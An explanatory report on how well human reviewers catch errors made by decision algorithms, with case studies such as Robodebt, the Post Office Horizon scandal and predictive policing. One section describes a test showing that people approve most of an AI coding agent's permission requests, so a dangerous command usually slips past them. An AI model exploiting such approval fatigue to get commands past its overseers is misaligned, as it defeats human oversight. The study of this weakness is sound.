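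Performance targets can undermine a reviewer's authority even where no rule forbids overrides. Employees were formally responsible for checking Robodebt's debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number of notices, according to the EDPS. Extra work can also discourage overrides, as it did for Beck's online workers. An office can even out the effort by requiring a short reason for every decision, whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the output.

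Some reviewers have the authority to correct a case but use it to serve their employer. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The study used two AI systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An office that wants reviewers to protect applicants should therefore make that an explicit part of their job.

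### Competence in the task

A competent reviewer can judge the case without the algorithm. An office can test this by giving reviewers past cases whose correct result it knows, hiding the algorithm's output, and comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people improved on an AI mainly in tasks that they did better than the AI did alone. The office should break the results down by type of case, since reviewers who are less accurate than the algorithm overall may still be more accurate on some types, such as claims from self-employed people.

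A competent reviewer also understands what the output means. Police and judges in Spain's Basque Country use EPV-R, a scale for predicting severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed its recommendations uncritically.

### Time for each case

An office needs to know how long a careful review takes and how much time its reviewers have for each case. It can measure the first by timing experienced staff on a sample of cases when no other cases are waiting. It can calculate the second by dividing the reviewers' available working time by the number of cases.

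If a careful review of a flagged claim takes 20 minutes, the 925 flags in the earlier benefit office example would take about 308 hours. If that many flags arrive every month and each reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on them, the office needs three reviewers. With only one, each claim gets less than eight minutes. Lowering the threshold for a flag would add more claims and leave less time for each unless the office hires more reviewers.

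Software can record how long each file stays open. If most files take five minutes to read but reviewers close them after 40 seconds, the reviewers are not reading them. A long viewing time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because people leave files open while they do something else. Content moderators on social media are an extreme case, because they often have only seconds to judge material that an automated system has flagged.

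### Information beyond the output

A reviewer needs the original documents or a conversation with the applicant to discover that an input is wrong or that a decisive fact is missing. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's inputs can at most notice that it weighted them badly. An office can measure how often reviewers open the documents and how many overrides are based on a fact the algorithm did not have.

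Extra information can also make decisions more erratic, as it apparently did for the weaker bail judges. An office could therefore give a new source of information to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first, then compare the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

### Judging before seeing the output

Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think about a case before they can rely on the system's answer. In one version, the reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the system's answer. After seeing it, the reviewer either keeps the decision or changes it and gives a reason.

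Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately received a suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

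Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first is therefore better suited to algorithms that are often wrong, as with the office's flags, than to those that are nearly always right. It also doesn't remove the output's influence, since some of Rosbach's pathologists gave up correct estimates they had made two weeks earlier.

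Recording the first judgement also lets the office count how often the output turned a right judgement into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

### Warnings, confidence scores and explanations

Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes is easy but has limited effects. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but overlooked as many problems that the aid had not announced as people without the training. Showing trainees actual failures may work better than a general warning, and the EDPS cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

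A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. It is useful only if it is accurate. An office can check this against past cases, where about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% should have been correct. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. But the scores alone did not improve people's decisions, perhaps because people also need to know something the AI does not.

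Explanations are meant to help a reviewer spot a bad reason. If a flag rests mainly on an income figure, the reviewer can check the payslip to see whether the figure is out of date. But an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy dropped significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

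Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) did find that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check. A pointer to the payslip makes checking easier, but a list of the factors that raised a score mostly describes the model.

One experiment found both effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced its recommendation. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer changes from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to feel that it was responsible for the result,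 and both attitudes were associated with more such changes. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so this account of the causes is less certain.

### Which cases people should see

Review does more good where more of the outputs are wrong, so an office can send reviewers the cases where the algorithm's output is uncertain, along with those where an error would do the most harm.

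The best evidence for this approach comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each image and sent most of them to one radiologist. It sent the riskiest to two, who could see the software's marks on suspicious areas. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the reading workload fell by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Between screenings, when missed cancers tend to surface, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

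The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from varying the number of readers per case and how much came from the marks. A radiologist also looked at every image, including those with low scores. An office that lets low-risk cases through unseen has no such protection against errors the algorithm makes with high confidence. It should at least have people check a random sample of those cases, though this will often reveal a mistake only after the decision has taken effect.

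For the most serious decisions, an office may want two reviewers. Suppose either can override a flag, and each has the 40% catch rate and 3% false override rate from the earlier example. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, of the wrong flags and override about 6% of the right ones. They would correct about 304 of the 475 wrong flags and wrongly override about 27 of the 450 right ones, compared with 190 and about 14 for one reviewer.

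In practice, two people often make the same mistakes. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong instructions and missed unannounced problems as often as people working alone. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision may simply agree with it. The EDPS therefore distinguishes this kind of review from parallel review, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided.

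### Planting cases with known answers

An office can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping known errors into their work. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns at once whether they spotted the item. This keeps screeners attentive and produces a record of their performance.

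A benefit office could take old claims whose correct result it has established independently, attach a wrong output to some of them, and mix them all into the ordinary queue. It would make these claims look like the rest and stop them before any letter goes out. Some should have the right output, so that the office can also measure how often reviewers override correct outputs.

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags and its reviewers override 20 of them. The estimated catch rate (c) is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. With n planted cases, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is approximately:

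Margin of error = 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 40% of 50 planted cases, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 26% and 54%. Halving the margin to about 7 points would take four times as many planted cases, or 200.

A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose the office also plants 50 correct flags and reviewers override two of them. That is a false override rate of 4%, with a range of about 0.5% to 14%. (This range comes from an exact method, because the formula above is unreliable for so few overrides.) Even if the catch rate is as low as 26% and the false override rate as high as 14%, reviewing the 925 flags still fixes about 125 errors and adds about 62. But to review all 10,000 claims, the office needs a false override rate below roughly 2%, and it cannot tell from 50 cases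 whether its rate is that low.

The same figures are a very poor measure of individual reviewers. If ten reviewers see five wrong flags each, one who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Ranking or disciplining staff on such a result would be unfair.

The margin of error accounts only for chance. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which is hard because nobody knows all the real ones. Beck's workers caught far more misspelt figures than mistakes that required knowledge of the rules, so an office that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate its catch rate. Errors found through appeals are realistic, but they leave out the ones nobody noticed. Planting too many errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. An office that wants to know about missed cases must plant unflagged ones too.

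### What an override log should record

A log that contains only overrides is of little use, because the errors that reviewers accepted are missing from it. For every reviewed case, the office should record:

- The output and any score or explanation on the reviewer's screen, with the version of the algorithm.
- The reviewer's judgement before seeing the output, if the process asks for one.
- The final decision and how long the file was open.
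- The fact behind an override and where the reviewer found it.
- Any later appeal, investigation or correction.

If the office hides the algorithm's output from a reviewer, the software should still store it, a practice Wang and Baiocchi describe as silent deployment. The office can then compare the decision the reviewer made alone with the algorithm's recommendation.

The override rate alone does not show whether review works. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Nobody can tell how well the officers did without knowing how many of those recommendations were right.

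A high override rate isn't reassuring either. With a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%, the office's reviewers override about 204 of the 925 flags, or 22%. Someone who overrode 22% of the flags at random would have the same override rate but would fix only about 105 errors and add 99. The office can use planted cases and later outcomes to tell the two apart. A target for the number of overrides would only encourage reviewers to override more often.

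The log is still useful for finding patterns. If reviewers in several teams keep overriding flags on people who have just moved house, the address data may be at fault. Reviewers will record honest reasons only if managers do not use the log to punish disagreement.

### When there is more to approve than anyone can read

When software produces requests faster than people can read them, people start approving them out of habit. One example is Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI agent writes and runs code on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this habit "approval fatigue". A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission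 checks switched off.

Most of the commands that people are asked to approve during coding work are probably safe. To test how closely people read these permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 requests sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

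An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so asking a person as well would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic has made this check the default for most of its individual and team customers.

The company tested its own product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so the false override rate is unknown for both the people and the automated check. Even so, a catch rate this low for clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence that frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard.

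People examine some requests more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, but they show that users are willing to say no. A person is likely to pay more attention when asked to decide once on a plan, and again before an irreversible step, than when asked about every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

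### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

Reviewers who rely on an algorithm every day may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

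*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, whether doctors used AI in an examination depended on the date. In the examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier ones and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (range 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

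The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is one possible explanation, since busier doctors may look less carefully. The analysis covers 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

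A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
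| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain, but for experienced doctors the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%. The trial lacked a group that never used AI, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They might also have improved with practice, which could hide a loss.

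Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish figures may reflect a habit of looking less carefully more than a loss of knowledge. Beginners may even benefit from AI, as *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded from a comparison of just six doctors.

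Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they're not good* reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey can't show whether they are losing skills, but an employer can test for that.

An employer can check whether reviewers are losing skill by withholding the algorithm's output in some cases and tracking their unaided accuracy over time. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the employer also needs a comparison group that has never used it. Withholding the output may not prevent a loss of skill. The Polish doctors worked without AI in almost half of their later examinations, and their detection rate was still lower.

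### What good review costs

Reviewing the 925 flags for 20 minutes each takes 308 hours and removes a net total of about 176 errors, or about an hour and three quarters of staff time per error removed. Adding a second independent reviewer removes about 101 more, at three hours each. Planted cases and separate first judgements also take time. The system correctly flagged 450 ineligible claimants, so the office spends nearly half of its reviewing time on correct flags.

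Review makes applicants wait. Someone who needs money for food may prefer getting a quick payment that the office checks later over waiting six weeks for a careful decision. Review also makes results less consistent. An office can measure the inconsistency by having two reviewers decide some of the same cases separately, and reduce it by having them discuss their disagreements and write down what they decide. Removing it entirely would also remove the discretion that lets a reviewer respond to an unforeseen fact.

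If the office can pay for only 150 hours, it could review every flag for about ten minutes or roughly half of them for the full 20. The second option is probably better if a hurried reviewer catches very little, but only if the office does not refuse the other claimants without a review. It could pay them for now and check their claims when staff are free.

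## What happens to errors that are left standing

Even a well-run review misses some wrong results. If the benefit office's reviewers catch 40% of the 475 wrong flags, 285 eligible claimants still lose their benefit. Such an error can last for years, because each claimant usually has to disprove it alone and may not try. It can also spread, because the same fault affects other people and because other offices treat the result as fact.

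### One fault in every similar case

Unlike a caseworker who misreads a single payslip, an algorithm with a faulty rule makes the same mistake about everyone whose records fit the rule, and repeats it each time it runs.

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that checked welfare recipients' reports against tax records, had a fault of this kind. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Where the Department of Human Services had no better evidence, it divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

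Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 in each of 10 fortnights. In the other 16, she earns nothing and draws benefits. She reports all of this correctly.

| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefit | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,600 each | A$0 each | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

Under a simplified benefit that pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a recipient who earns nothing for 16 fortnights is entitled to A$8,800. If the department wrongly treats her as having earned A$1,000 each fortnight, it calculates her entitlement as A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,600 in total, and demands A$7,200 that she does not owe.

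Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. People who move on and off benefits often have irregular work, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the department applied it to. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called it "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

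*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. The government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

The recipients had to show that the department was wrong. Some of the alleged debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, so somebody who disputed one might need payslips from an employer that no longer existed. Others confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without knowing that the department would then average it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not answer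 the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Markers in the files should have excluded some of them or brought them extra help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed.

### Warnings that settled only single cases

Officials had reason to doubt income averaging before Robodebt began, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit social security law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to the summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

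People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia refers to numerous decisions in which the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each one applied only to the case being decided. If the department had appealed, a higher tier would have had to rule on the method in public. Instead, the department accepted its losses and kept averaging other people's income. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the social services department left that advice as a draft.

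The scheme ended after a recipient brought a test case in the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action. The settlement, usually reported as A$1.2 billion, consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts and included about A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

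### When the law presumes that the computer worked

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, generally had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. They also had to sign off the accounts before a branch could start the next trading period. To stay open, some signed figures they did not believe, which created documents that appeared to confirm Horizon's errors. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

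Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 people based on Horizon's figures. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025, covering compensation and the human impact, which he calls "disastrous". According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the harm ranged from having to repay small sums to wrongful imprisonment. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, he also concluded that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate.

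A change in the law of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced statements from evidence unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected their accuracy. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who complained that sound prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section.

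Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, after which the prosecution must prove that it worked. This was hard for subpostmasters, who had only a screen and a printout, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Jo Hamilton, a wrongly convicted subpostmaster, told Computer Weekly that the accused should not have to prove that the computer wasn't working.

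The Post Office also fought hard to defend its version of events. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic investigators examining the complaints, and it later spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in the High Court that Horizon was to blame. These details come from Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The subpostmasters won in 2019, when the court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

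There is still a reasonable case for some presumption. Courts handle many driving offences that rely on device readings, and almost every fraud case involves messages or emails. If Parliament simply restored section 69, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message. The old rule might not have stopped the Horizon convictions either, since an honest but misinformed witness could have vouched for the system.

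The ministry's call for evidence therefore suggested a change limited to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud alerts. The change would exclude messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Excluding text messages makes sense because a device only stores them, but excluding breathalyser readings makes less sense because the device calculates them.

The call for evidence closed in April 2025. Peers have since proposed an amendment in the House of Lords, and Lord Stockwood, a minister, said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. Until Parliament or the courts change the rule, defendants still have to raise the first doubt about software they usually cannot inspect.

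### Silence that counts as an admission

MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013, put an even heavier burden on the people it accused. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the claimant had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether they had deliberately given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically make a finding of fraud.

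Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. These people learned of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. The agency treated a failure to answer as evidence of guilt, although often nobody had read the message. Britain's tax authority made a similar assumption in its child benefit checks. It stopped payments to parents when incomplete travel records showed them leaving the country but not returning.

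The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It judged 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings to be wrong, and 44% of another 22,589 that involved staff to some degree. The lower rate does not show how much the staff helped, because their cases were not chosen at random and may have been clearer. But a 44% error rate is still far too high for fraud findings.

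Organisations can also treat silence as confirmation even without a formal rule. If few people complain, a manager may take this as evidence that the system works and use the uncontested results as correct answers when testing or training its successor.

### Results that follow a person

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, accusations affected how the tax authority treated people afterwards. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to account for it later. If a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs or could not produce a document, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped select applications for checking, and one of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

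The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. It also kept a register of suspected fraud that listed about 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it. Staff could consult the register when deciding on other requests, so an untested suspicion could become a reason to refuse them.

Dutch parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh, all-or-nothing reading of the law. The authority could therefore cite its court victories as proof that it was right. In the Robodebt appeals, by contrast, the Australian tribunal rejected the method, but the department ignored the implications for other cases. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

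### Patrols that follow their own records

When an algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions, an early error can affect what it learns next. In predictive policing, for example, software uses records of past incidents to estimate where crime will occur. The police patrol those places, and whatever they find there is added to the records used for the next estimate.

Lum and Isaac simulated this process in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the areas it targeted with estimates of drug use based on public health data. When they updated the records with crimes that extra patrols would discover, the algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics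 Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that those neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, and describes a similar feedback loop in hiring software that learns from an employer's past choices.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why this happens. Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one area, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record there. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and each discovery adds one record. Nobody records anything in the other area that day. On average, then:

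New records in B ÷ new records in A = (patrols in B ÷ patrols in A) × (crime rate in B ÷ crime rate in A)

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and the areas start with equal records. The first new records arrive in a ratio of 1.1 to 1, which matches the crime rates. Once the patrols shift to that ratio too, new records arrive at 1.21 to 1, because B now has both more crime and more police looking for it. Those records then send even more patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B receives all the patrols, although a division that matched the crime rates would give it about 52%.

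If the two areas have identical crime rates, the final division of the officer's time depends on the starting records and on chance. If each area starts with one record, every final division is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 90% of the time in one area even though both have the same amount of crime.

The proof shows which way patrols drift but not how fast. If the crime rates are 10% and 11% and each area starts with 50 records, it would take on average more than a trillion recorded crimes for B to receive 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. In a simulation based on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, a fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier area. After 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went there.

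Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. In the simulations, they reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that police discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the records. In simulations with this correction, patrols settled around the right division. The correction assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which may well be false.

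These are simulations, and evidence from a real city is less alarming. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed an algorithm and days when they followed human analysts' maps. Two of its three authors had helped to found PredPol. The trial concerned burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. Because the analysts drew their maps from the same police records that the algorithm used, the trial cannot rule out a bias that both shared.

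A benefit office that investigates only flagged claims has the same problem as the police in the model. It finds fraud only among the kinds of people it already suspects, and a new model trained on those findings will flag them again. Investigating some unflagged claims at random would give the office records that do not depend on the old model.

### A discretion that nobody coded

An algorithm can also become wrong when the law changes and nobody updates the software. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss required tasks such as appointments and job applications. After repeated failures, a person enters a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse can lead to their payment being cancelled. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

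Before April 2022, if an official found no reasonable excuse, the law required them to cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". From then on, officials also had to consider whether cancellation was suitable, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, so officials still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and the system cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded that there was none. An official therefore looked at every case but answered only one of the two questions the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful.

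The employment department believed the amendment merely confirmed existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would involve and described a meeting about it as "critically important". After the department assured it that nothing would change, the agency raised no further concerns.

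Quality checks missed the fault because they relied on the same assumption. The department tested whether its software followed the business rules, the written instructions for the program, but could not show that anyone had tested whether it followed the law. Checkers at Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they believed the law supported these.

The fault went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers advising the department on another matter raised it. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave the department enough certainty to act. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk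 that its lawyers were right. Another 45 people lost payments after the pause, because it did not cover a related section of the law until late September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number of people as 9,642, apparently because the Ombudsman's first report printed the footnote number 2 directly after 964. The harm was serious even at the lower number. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

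Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, so the count measures unlawful decisions, not how many people should have kept their money. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received repayments averaging about A$1,445. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old information to support their claims, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

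### What appeal figures reveal

Organisations often cite appeals as protection against errors, and low appeal numbers as evidence of accuracy. One of the largest sets of appeal figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own. The plans require advance approval for many treatments. Some insurers use algorithms in these decisions, but the published totals do not count those cases separately.

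KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reported that the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. They therefore reversed about 9.6% of all denials.

None of these figures is the error rate. As with Australia's aged care reviews, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 81.7% probably overstates the share of denials that were wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, and the first decision may have been right on the information available at the time. The 9.6% leaves out every wrong denial that nobody challenged. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 97.9%, if all the unchallenged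 ones were wrong.

Reviewing a sample of decisions, appealed or not, greatly narrows the range. The inspector general of the US health department had reviewers examine 250 denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures cover a different year and use a different standard, so the comparison isn't exact, but 13% is much closer to the share of all denials that insurers reversed than to the share of appeals that succeeded.

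In other systems, the same figures can mislead in the opposite direction. In the first version of the benefit office example, the reviewers corrected only 20 wrong flags, so the office refused 455 eligible and 450 ineligible claimants. Suppose 46 of the eligible claimants appeal and win, and nobody else appeals.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that claimants appeal against | 46 ÷ 905 | 5% |
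| Appeals that succeed | 46 ÷ 46 | 100% |
| Refusals that the office reverses | 46 ÷ 905 | 5% |
| Refusals that are wrong | 455 ÷ 905 | 50% |

A manager who sees that the office reverses 5% of its refusals might conclude that 95% of them are right, when half are wrong.

The success rate of appeals also depends on what the appeal body may change. Dutch judges who applied the all-or-nothing rule left wrong results in place. Appeal figures are most useful as a warning. If appeals often succeed for the same reason, something in the system is probably at fault, even if few people appealed.

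### Why an old error is worth correcting

The simplest reason to correct an error is that somebody has lost something they had a right to. This holds however well the system works on average. An office that decides 99% of cases correctly still owes the remaining people their money. When the error is an accusation, the harm is more than financial. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the finding that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

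Correcting an error can also reveal what is wrong with the system. If a fixed rule produced a wrong result, it probably did the same to everyone with similar records, whereas a caseworker's slip in one file is weak evidence of errors in others. The first successful appeal against a debt calculated by averaging should have made the department doubt every other debt calculated that way. An office learns this only if it records why a decision was wrong and tells someone who can change the rule.

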